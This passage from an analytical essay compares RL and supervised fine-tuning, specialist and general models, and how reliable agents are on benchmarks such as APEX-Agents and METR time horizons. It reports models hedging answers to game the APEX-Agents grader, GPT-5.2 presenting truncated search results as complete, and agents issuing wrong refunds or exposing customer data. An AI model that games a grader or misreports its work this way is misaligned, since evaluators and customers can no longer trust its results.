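Several researchers think RL transfers better than SFT. Xi and colleagues review earlier work in which SFT often made models lose general abilities while RL tended to preserve them. The training objectives may explain this difference. SFT minimises −log π(y|x), so the tokens to which the model gave low probability have the most effect on training. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. An example in an unfamiliar style can therefore change the model a lot. RL starts from the model's own attempts, so it mostly adjusts what the model was already likely to do.

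Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, found a large difference between two ways of training a 7B model on ten kinds of optimisation puzzle, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In one, a program checked whether each of the model's solutions was valid and compared its quality with that of a standard algorithm's solution. In the other, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), another copy of the model imitated 10,000 solutions by a much larger model.

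| | Puzzles with a valid solution | Average on five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.6 | 50.4 |
| After SFT | 56.8 | 38.4 |
| After RL | 93.1 | 53.6 |

The five other tests covered logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Scores on all five fell after SFT and rose after RL. But the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was also 25 times as high in the SFT run, and that run trained on text from a different model, so gentler SFT might have lowered the scores less.

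The paper credits the RL gains to an "optimization mindset" of proposing, judging and refining solutions, but a control run makes this doubtful. When Li and colleagues trained the model on mathematics instead of puzzles, it gained 3.5 points on the same five tests, slightly more than the 3.2 from puzzles. Two of the five tests are in mathematics, which favors the mathematics run, but that run also improved instruction following more, by 7.0 points against 6.1. Perhaps almost any RL with a reliable grader would have made this model better at reading a request and answering in the right form.

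SFT doesn't always harm other abilities, either. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, used no RL at all. They trained a 27B model on 2,852 recordings of another model working at a command line, on tasks from 25 professional fields. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests this kind of work, rose from 46.8% to 60.7%. It also improved on tests in which it had to serve customers or automate office work:

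| Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 5.5 | 17.2 |
| VitaBench | 20.5 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench Airline | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 84.9 | 87.5 |

Scores on five reasoning tests also went up, but some of these gains are tiny. On the AIME mathematics competition, the score rose from 93.3% to 96.7%, which is one more correct answer out of 30.

The recordings may explain why this SFT worked so much better than the SFT on puzzles. They average 53 turns, and many show the other model noticing that something has gone wrong and correcting it, which ordinary expert examples rarely show. The choice of demonstrations also mattered in the slide experiment at Peking University and Alibaba.

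*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested SFT and RL separately and together on three small Alibaba models, using 85 machine-built environments that imitate services in areas such as travel, shopping and finance. On BFCL's multi-turn conversations, the 4B model scored highest, at 48.5%, after SFT followed by RL, compared with 44.3% after SFT alone, 41.4% after RL alone and 33.5% before training.

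The paper claims strong generalisation across kinds of benchmark, and its averages support this for the full recipe. But the averages hide a loss on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks:

| Model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 22.8 | 10.5 | 16.7 |
| 4B | 13.2 | 4.4 | 12.3 |
| 8B | 21.9 | 12.3 | 13.2 |

SFT caused most of the decline in other skills, and RL then reversed some of it. This fits the view that RL is less harmful. But RL alone also lowered the 8B model's average across τ²-Bench from 32.3% to 29.1%, so neither method guarantees that training on new tasks will leave other skills intact.

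### More tasks and more environments

If Amodei and Mechanize are right, scores on held-out tasks should keep rising as developers add environments. The published curves are short and suggest small gains.

*Forge* says that task diversity drives generalisation more than the quantity of data. These are its average scores on the five outside tests as the number of kinds of puzzle increased:

| Kinds of puzzle in training | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
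|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outside score | 50.4 | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 53.6 |

Going from three kinds of puzzle to ten added only 0.6 points to the average. Scores on individual tests changed by more than that for no obvious reason, and one mathematics score fell by 1.6 points between seven kinds and ten. In a separate run, Li and colleagues trained only on the round-trip puzzle, and the average still reached 52.9%, so one kind of puzzle gave nearly 80% of the gain from all ten. These results suggest that RL produced most of the improvement and that the variety of puzzles added little.

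In every puzzle, the model gets a complete problem and has to give one answer. That makes the puzzles more like new tasks under old rules than new environments, by the argument in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*.

Xu and colleagues trained each of their three models on 50, 75 and 85 environments, and scores on BFCL conversations rose with each increase. They report diminishing returns because the step from 50 to 75 helped more than the step from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the first gain would be two and a half times the second even if every environment helped equally. The comparison shows diminishing returns only if the first gain was larger than that.

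Comparisons between projects show that the number of environments alone is a poor guide to how much a model improves. Xu and colleagues tested models from two other teams that had started from the same Alibaba models. The table gives the change in each model's average score on four benchmarks.

| Project | Environments | Change in the 4B model | Change in the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvFactory | 85 | +6.7 | +4.2 |
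| EnvScaler | 191 | +5.5 | +3.5 |
| AWM | 526 | +1.4 | −0.6 |

The project with the most environments did worst. The teams also used different training methods and numbers of tasks, and the team with the best result reported the comparison. Still, a developer who buys hundreds of environments without checking what models learn from each one could easily waste money.

More training on the same kind of task doesn't always help. The command-line model kept improving on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as Zou and colleagues increased its recordings from 1,000 to nearly 3,000, with no sign of levelling off. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a held-in test, so these gains don't show whether transfer to other tasks was still growing. In Surge's office experiment, a second pass through the same 363 tasks didn't help, and a third made the model worse. Mehta and colleagues suspect overfitting, where a model adapts too closely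 to its training examples, and suggest that new tasks would be more useful than repetition.

Variety in harnesses could matter too, because a harness determines how a model sees its tools and what information it retains. Zou and colleagues made all their recordings in Terminus2 and also used it for Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0. Some of the held-in gain may therefore come from familiarity with Terminus2 rather than skill at the work. Separating the two would require training and testing the model in several harnesses.

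It's also unclear how these results would change with much larger models. Xi's two models had almost the same average held-out gain, 3.3 points for the 3B and 3.4 for the 7B. In the EnvFactory experiment, the 4B model gained more than the 1.7B or the 8B. In Google's FLAN experiment, whether varied training helped or hurt depended on the model's size. The largest model in the 2026 experiments is GLM 4.6, and Surge trained it in only one environment. None of these experiments directly tests Amodei's prediction for a leading model trained in thousands of environments.

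### How much of the gain carries over

It is tempting to divide the held-out gain by the held-in gain and call the result a rate of transfer. The results vary widely:

| Experiment | Held-in gain | Average outside gain | Outside gain as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, average of five 7B models | 41.5 | 3.4 | 8% |
| Mehta and colleagues, computer shop | 11.4 | 5.2 | 45% |
| Mehta and colleagues, office tasks | 17.5 | 5.4 | 31% |
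| Li and colleagues, puzzles with RL | 63.5 | 3.2 | 5% |
| Zou and colleagues, command line | 13.9 | 7.8 | 56% |

For the command-line model, the outside figure is the average of the four tests of customer service and office work.

The gains on outside tasks are fairly similar, between about 3 and 8 points. Most of the variation in the last column comes from the held-in gains. A small model that starts very bad at a simple game can gain 50 or 60 points, some of them by learning to type valid commands. A much larger model in a complicated simulated firm has no such easy gains. The low ratio for the games therefore doesn't show that their skills transferred worse.

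Percentage points also mean different things on different tests. A model that scores 91% can gain at most 9 points, while one that scores 19% can gain 81. An alternative is to calculate the share of failures that training removed:

$$\text{share of failures removed}=\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{100-\text{before}}$$

Training removed 15% of the model's failures in the computer shop. On the outside tests, it removed 50% of failures at calling several functions, 24% at calling one, 24% in retail conversations and 8% on Toolathlon. By this measure, the model improved more on three of the four outside tests than in the shop, although it gained fewer points on each of those three.

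Neither measure is right for every purpose. Both also depend on the choice of outside tests, because a customer-service test is bound to make a model trained in customer service look better than it is. The ratios can show that held-in scores usually rise more than held-out ones, but a developer can't conclude from them that, say, 30% of any lesson will carry over.

### What carries over

The gains on tests unlike the training tasks seem to come mainly from habits that are useful across many programs and professions. The SearchQA model learned to search for the details that mattered. The office model learned to test its work, reread less and keep track of the original request while fixing something else.

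RL doesn't always teach models to check their work. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort their trained models' failures into types, and in every environment, more than 10% of the failures came from models that were confident of an answer and didn't check it. Both groups' graders scored the final result, but Surge's office tasks were much longer and more complicated, and its model had also learned from Kimi K2.6's successful attempts. Either difference might explain why Surge's model learned to check its work and Xi and colleagues' models often didn't. Only an experiment that varied the two separately could show which.

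Knowledge of an interface carries over less well. In AlfWorld, a model has to learn which commands the simulated house accepts, and none of the 16 models trained elsewhere scored above 33.4%. Models also lost track of what they were doing more often in unfamiliar environments. In WebShop, models trained there contradicted themselves or forgot an earlier step in 4.3% of their failures, compared with 21.9% for models trained elsewhere.

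Practice at Surge's computer shop can't teach a model local facts about another shop, such as how many days it allows for returns. But it could teach the model to look up the limit, or ask the manager, before promising a refund.

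## Whether models tuned for one profession beat general models

A doctor's training wouldn't fit in a prompt the way a shop's return policy does. Developers who want a model to have that training can make a separate medical model, usually by training a general model further on medical papers and exam questions, or they can train one general model on material from every profession.

Specialist and general models can train on the same expert examples. Comparing a medical model with a general one therefore tests whether doctors need their own model, but it doesn't show whether collecting the doctors' examples was necessary, because the general model may have trained on them too.

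### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

*BloombergGPT* (March 2023) describes a model with 50.6 billion parameters that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch to test whether financial data would improve results on financial tasks. About half of the 569 billion training tokens came from financial documents. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month.

In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 on public financial tests and took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper. The last row of the table below gives accuracy. The other rows give F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the right items and includes few wrong ones.

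| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Best of three older general models | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood of financial news (PhraseBank) | 86 | 51 | 50 | 84 |
| Mood of news and posts (FiQA) | 88.1 | 75.1 | 53.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in contracts | 56.7 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 82.7 |
| Calculations from financial reports (ConvFinQA) | 76.5 | 43.4 | 36.3 | 61.2 |

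GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, twice by more than 30 points. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size or training data, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from more computing, better methods or financial text in its training data. The older general models are a fairer comparison, and two of the three were larger than BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT beat the best of them on four tasks, by 22 points on FiQA, and practically tied on the fifth. Financial text probably helped a model of that generation, but a better general model helped more.

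### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

Google's first medical model, Med-PaLM, scored 67.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Flan-PaLM, the general model Google had tuned to make it, scored 67.6%. The tuning didn't raise the exam score, but physicians thought Med-PaLM's long answers were much better than Flan-PaLM's.

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes the next version, Med-PaLM 2, which was built on a stronger general model, PaLM 2. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2 on 193,000 multiple-choice questions and 64 questions that needed long answers, repeating the 64 until they made up a quarter of the training mixture. Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5% on MedQA, while GPT-4's base version, without any post-training, scored 86.1%.

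That November, a Microsoft team got GPT-4 to 90.2% without changing its parameters. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, call their method Medprompt. It works like this:

1. GPT-4 answers the questions in MedQA's training set and writes out its reasoning. A program discards every question it gets wrong.
2. For each test question, the program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning.
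3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

With a simple prompt containing five examples, GPT-4 had scored 81.4%.

Nori and colleagues say their methods remove the need for expert-curated content. This is true of the reasoning. In a separate test with fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with reasoning written by clinicians and 86.9% with reasoning it wrote itself. But the first step still needs thousands of exam questions with correct answers, which Microsoft let GPT-4 look up in the same dataset that Google had used to tune Med-PaLM 2.

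A year later, the lookup was no longer needed. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found in *From Medprompt to o1* that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt, and that adding five examples lowered its score. It also scored 98.2% on 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, which it can't have memorised because the exam took place after its training data ended. OpenAI had used RL to train o1-preview to reason before answering, but didn't publish how much of that training was medical.

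### The same model with and without medical training

GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 came from different companies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of medical training. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with the general models they were built from, so the medical training was the only difference within each pair.

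Earlier researchers often used one prompt for every model, which could favour the specialist, and didn't check whether the differences could be due to chance. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model from as many as 110 candidates, and counted a win only if it was statistically significant. The table shows how often the medical model did better or worse than its base model.

| Test | Examples in prompt | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
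|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned both models in each pair on each test's training questions. The medical models scored an average of 1.6% higher on knowledge questions, but did not score higher on clinical notes.

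Many of these models had trained mainly on research articles, which fits Tom Reed's complaint that general data contains writing about work but no record of people doing it. The two that gained most on clinical notes, Med42-v1 and Clinical Camel, had also trained on exam questions and conversations. But their base model, Llama-2-70B, hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so the conversations may only have taught them how to answer questions.

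Later comparisons suggest that medical training mostly helps a model recall information. *MedMeta* (2026) compared how well Google's MedGemma and the general Gemma drew conclusions from medical studies. When the models received source material, neither experts nor model judges found a significant difference. When the models worked from memory, the model judges rated MedGemma higher. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested critical reading of biomedical articles with the full text supplied, and found a significant difference in only one pair of models. A hospital might therefore get more from a good search system than from a tuned model, as *MedMeta* suggests.

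Fitness coaching is an exception. In *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned both Alibaba's general Qwen3-8B and their own fitness model, FitOne-8B, for topics from professional exams. FitOne scored about 12% higher on programme design and 16% higher on exercise technique. Even before this fine-tuning, it beat the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. FitOne's developers ran the comparison themselves, but specialist training may also add more in coaching if general models know less about it than about medicine.

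Specialist models do much worse than the leading general ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on medical cases, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, higher than every medical model. GPT-5.2 also outscored the counselling models in *PsychePass* (2026), although those were competitive on empathy, which their developers often train for. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), four science models averaged 25.0% and 24 general models averaged 37.3%. Its researchers point out that the models also differed in size and training. So did the models in the other two comparisons.

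### Two verdicts on OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a service that answers doctors' clinical questions. The company estimates that about 40% of physicians use it, according to an article by Spichak for the medical publisher JMIR. Two studies have compared it with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that general models did better than specialized clinical tools. *Nature Medicine* later published a version that tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. On exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician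 tests*. On open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions without knowing which system had written each answer. They judged OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, with no preference in the rest. OpenEvidence also beat Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

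Each study took its real questions from people who already used a product from one side of the comparison. Vishwanath and colleagues used questions from an institution's ChatGPT system, and Feng and colleagues used questions from OpenEvidence. In the first study, 12 physicians scored answers one at a time against a rubric, while in the second, physicians in the relevant specialty chose which of two answers they preferred. In the first study's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer accepted that general models may score higher on standard tests but thought the original design was too flawed to support the study's conclusions.

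The second study has obvious weaknesses too. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. But OpenEvidence also led on questions from HealthBench, a separate collection, where its net advantage in accuracy was 14 points rather than 25.

Neither study shows how much specialist fine-tuning contributed, because both compare whole products. A product can do well because it searches better sources or writes answers in a form doctors like. There is also little independent evidence on whether either kind of system improves patients' health, as Spichak notes.

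### Small models with one job

A specialist model can be worth having if it does one job nearly as well as the best general model for much less money. The last column of the financial table includes examples such as a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which came within about one point of GPT-4 on FiQA. RoBERTa-large has roughly 355 million parameters, about 1/140 as many as BloombergGPT. Computing per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so RoBERTa-large would need less than 1% of BloombergGPT's computing for the same text.

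A small tuned model beat GPT-4 by nine points on headlines. An older statistical program beat GPT-4 by 26 points at finding names in contracts, although that test had only 98 samples. The same program scored 82.7 after training on similar contracts and 17.2 after training on a standard general dataset, so the choice of training examples made a large difference on this limited set of tasks. Today's general models may have caught up with these 2023 scores, but they would still cost more to run.

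A small specialist model can perform poorly for its size. In *LiveMedBench*, MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, while Qwen3-14B, a general model about half its size, scored 15.4%. The paper nevertheless calls specialist tuning a "potent strategy" for smaller models because MedGemma's score was close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 6.4%.

Results in narrower medical fields are mixed. Experts gave *GastroGPT*, a model customised for gastroenterology, an average of 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for general models, though the sample was small. On HIV questions, *HIVMedQA* (2025) found that MedGemma often ranked second but that the other medically tuned models didn't beat general ones.

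### What a model can lose

Training a model on cardiology questions changes parameters that it also uses for writing French and following instructions. The training score measures only cardiology, so the other skills can get worse without lowering it. Researchers call a severe loss of these skills catastrophic forgetting. In the SFT run on optimisation puzzles, for example, the model's scores on all the other tests fell.

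When the medical models could generate any text, they did worse than their base models in 34.8% of the knowledge comparisons. When Jeong and colleagues allowed only the letters of the answer options, that figure fell to 14.6%. Much of the damage was therefore probably to the models' ability to answer in the required form, not to their medical knowledge.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than the general version on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. The tuning had made the model rely too heavily on the components that respond to jargon, but hadn't reorganised its knowledge.

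Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less accurate. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on short factual questions and varied how many of the answers it didn't already know. It learned the unknown answers more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them it made more mistakes on other questions. Perhaps the training taught it to state things it had no basis for. Stopping training early or leaving out the unknown facts reduced these mistakes. But a hospital may be tuning a model specifically to add facts the model lacks. Supplying those facts through search instead avoids the problem.

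### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to include some general data in training. Bloomberg did this from the start, and BloombergGPT matched or beat comparable models on some general tests. Jiang and colleagues describe a method that learns how much of each kind of data to include by finding the mixture with the lowest error on examples kept out of training.

Another remedy, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), limits how the model can change. It freezes each large table of parameters, W, and trains two much smaller tables whose product is added to it:

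$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. The LoRA models forgot less but usually learned less too.

Dynamic fine-tuning, which Jiang and colleagues also describe, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 0.05 to the loss instead of 4.6. This keeps a few surprising words from dominating the training, but in a medical text those words may be the drug names the model is supposed to learn.

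### When a better general model arrives

None of these remedies keeps a tuned model up to date. A LoRA correction is fitted to the weights W of one base model, so when a better base model appears, the developer has to train and test a new correction. Jeong and colleagues note that developers usually release a medical version of each stronger open general model. By then, the new general model may already outperform the old medical one. On one public leaderboard of medical tests, the general Llama-3-8B outscored an earlier medical model with 70 billion parameters.

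The experts' questions, answers and rubrics remain useful after the model is replaced. The developer can use them to tune the next base model, or a data company can sell similar material to firms that make general models. Most of Mercor's revenue comes from such firms.

A general model's win over medical models is hard to interpret, because the leading developers don't publish a full account of their training data and outsiders can't tell what medical training the model had. If it beat every medical model without any medical post-training, that would be strong evidence against the view that each skill needs its own training. If it had trained on rubrics from a thousand doctors, the win would show only that doctors didn't need a separate model.

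A tie between a medical model and its base is also ambiguous, since the base may already have been trained on medical text, perhaps the same articles. A clear win is easier to interpret, because it means the extra training added something the base lacked. With three examples in the prompt, for instance, BioMistral-7B beat its base model on 46% of the medical knowledge tests and lost on none, though its scores were still fairly low.

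## Whether higher scores become dependable work

A law firm choosing between a specialist model and a general one needs to know more than their average scores. A model that completes 84% of its tasks could save the firm a lot of time or lead to a lawsuit, depending on whether anyone notices the failures.

The best models scored at about that level in late November 2026 on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of long tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. The best score in January was 24.0%.

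### From 24% to 84%

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor built the test. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out each client project, with emails, spreadsheets and slide decks. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete using the files from 33 such projects. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in one file and earnings in another. Each task has about four criteria, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. Other experts who tried 96 of the tasks took an average of 1.37 hours per task.

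| 2026 | Leading model | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 480 original |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 43.5% | 480 original |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 240 revised |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% | 240 revised |

Some of this rise comes from hedging rather than better models, as Mercor discovered in early July. A model could give one valuation based on the mean and another based on the median, and the grader would pass it if either was right. Mercor removed the scores of models that did this. That probably explains why Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* announced a new leader at 43.5%, lower than the 49.6% that had earlier put Gemini 3.5 Flash first.

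Mercor revised the test by keeping 80 tasks per job, adding missing details to the files and no longer giving credit for hedged answers (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*). The clearer tasks raised scores overall, so the rise of about 16 points between September and November is better evidence of progress than the rise of 60 points since January.

The November figure is probably pass@1. The September leaderboard ranked models by pass@1, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* calls the average share of criteria met its primary measure, and that gives partial credit. However, eight of the nine scores by job on that page match a whole number of passes out of 320, which is what 80 tasks with four attempts each would produce.

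Developers may also have prepared their models for the test. In January Mercor published all 480 tasks with their rubrics and correct outputs, and it sells more than 50,000 other tasks from the same network of experts. Training on this material is legitimate, but a model trained on it is then tested on tasks that are the same as or similar to its training data.

Scores also depend on how much computing each attempt may use. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 at medium effort on the original tasks, with a limit of two million tokens and half an hour per attempt. The model passed 26.6% of them. In January, Gemini 3 Flash reached 24.0% using an average of 5.3 million tokens.

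A model that does well on one set of legal tasks may do badly on another. Gemini 4 Argon led the legal part of APEX-Agents with 76.7%. It also led Harvey LAB, which has 1,749 tasks written by attorneys, but scored only 27.4%. Harvey LAB grades finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts, whereas 140 of the 160 legal tasks in the original APEX-Agents required only a written reply.

### The same task eight times

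In January, Mercor ran each agent eight times on every task, which shows how consistent the agents were as well as how often they succeeded.

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of eight (pass@8) | All eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |

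Gemini 3 Flash attempted each task eight times. It solved 13% of the tasks every time, 23% only sometimes and 63% never. If it had had the same 24% chance of success on every task, it would have solved 89% of them at least once and almost none all eight times. The tasks it solves only sometimes are the most dangerous for a firm, because a good result may persuade someone to stop checking later ones.

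Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same average, but Opus was more consistent. On another test, CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 had the highest average of the models tested, at 68%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67% but succeeded on all three attempts 58% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2, so a firm that chose by average score would have picked the less dependable model.

Consistency has improved since January. In September GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the revised APEX-Agents tasks on all four attempts, the best result of any model. But the gap between the share of tasks models could solve once and the share they could solve every time was wider than on the original test.

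Bennett and colleagues found that one cause was the models' inconsistent searching. Some tasks depend on a preference that a colleague had mentioned in an email, such as which method the firm uses for a valuation. A model would find and apply the preference on one attempt but not look for it on another. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of their runs, although they had been told in their instructions that relevant details might be there. Both did much better when they searched. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched in 93% of its runs.

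This kind of unreliability looks fairly easy to reduce, because the model already has the ability and only needs to use it more often. Surge's training on office tasks similarly made a model test its code more often.

### A hundred steps in a row

Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. Then

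$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

A model that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a task of 100 steps only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). To complete it 90% of the time, the model would need

$$p = 0.9^{1/100} \approx 0.9989$$

or about 99.9% per step. So its error rate would have to fall from one step in 100 to about one in 1,000.

The calculation makes long tasks look nearly hopeless, but it assumes that nobody ever fixes a mistake. Someone typing a report makes far more than one slip in 1,000 keystrokes, and most of them never reach the reader. If a model notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do any harm, the formula becomes

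$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1-(1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

| Mistakes per 100 steps | Share repaired | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 37% |
| 1 | Half | 61% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% |

Fixing nine out of ten mistakes helps as much as making a tenth as many. Habits that seem to transfer between tasks, such as testing one's work, could therefore matter a lot for long tasks.

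The January data from APEX-Agents don't fit the simple formula. Claude Opus 4.5 took an average of 19 steps per task and Gemini 3 Flash took 54. The formula would mean that Opus made a fatal mistake on 8.5% of its steps and Flash on only 2.6%, although Flash scored just six points higher overall. It's more likely that many of Flash's extra steps were searches and checks that had little chance of ruining the task.

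Extra steps don't always help, though. Vidgen and colleagues looked at tasks that the same agent had both passed and failed. The successful attempts were about six steps shorter on average, probably because failing agents often kept repeating an action that wasn't working.

In February 2026, Mehta and colleagues reported how often leading models met every criterion for a task in CoreCraft, Surge's simulated computer shop. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, did so on 30.8% of tasks, GPT-5.2 on 29.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 27.2%. These tasks seem to differ from the 150 that Surge used to test its own trained model.

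In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product. The shop's search tool returns at most ten results at a time, and the model mentioned this limit in its own request. It received exactly ten orders, the earliest from 18 November, and reported them as the full list. A person would probably have wondered why there were no orders from the first half of the month. The software gave no error message, so the answer would have been wrong even if every later step had been correct.

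Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate rose with effort, from 22.1% of the tasks at its ordinary setting to 26.2% at high effort and 30.8% at maximum. But some mistakes can't be undone by the time anyone notices them. Mehta and colleagues mention models that issued incorrect refunds or exposed customers' personal details.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a skilled person would need as its measure of a task's length. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is likely to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to find it. METR pays people to do the tasks, runs each model several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

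$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 80%. Neither figure describes how long an agent works by itself, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more, and warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that. The same model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to the technology writer Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

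A model with horizons of exactly 16 and 4 hours would have a β of 1, and we can use the curve to estimate what it could do more dependably. The last column of this table instead assumes, like the simple formula for steps, that errors occur independently at a constant rate and that the model never repairs them.

| Chance of success | Length of task, from METR's curve | Length of task, with independent errors |
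|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |

On either assumption, a model that succeeds half the time on jobs that take a person two days succeeds 99% of the time only on jobs that take a person about 15 minutes or less.

The 99% row is only a rough guide, since METR hasn't measured it. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape there. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, while outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Both estimates in the 99% row fall between 2 and 30 minutes.

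There is still a good argument for optimism. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed similar trends. If they all double every four months, the 99% horizon of the model in the table would take a little over two years to grow from 10 minutes to 16 hours. Models would then complete tasks dependably about two years after they could complete tasks of the same length half the time. That is a long wait for a firm that wants to let an agent work unsupervised this year, but the delay would be temporary, while some sceptics expect a permanent barrier.

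A horizon also doesn't show how much success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

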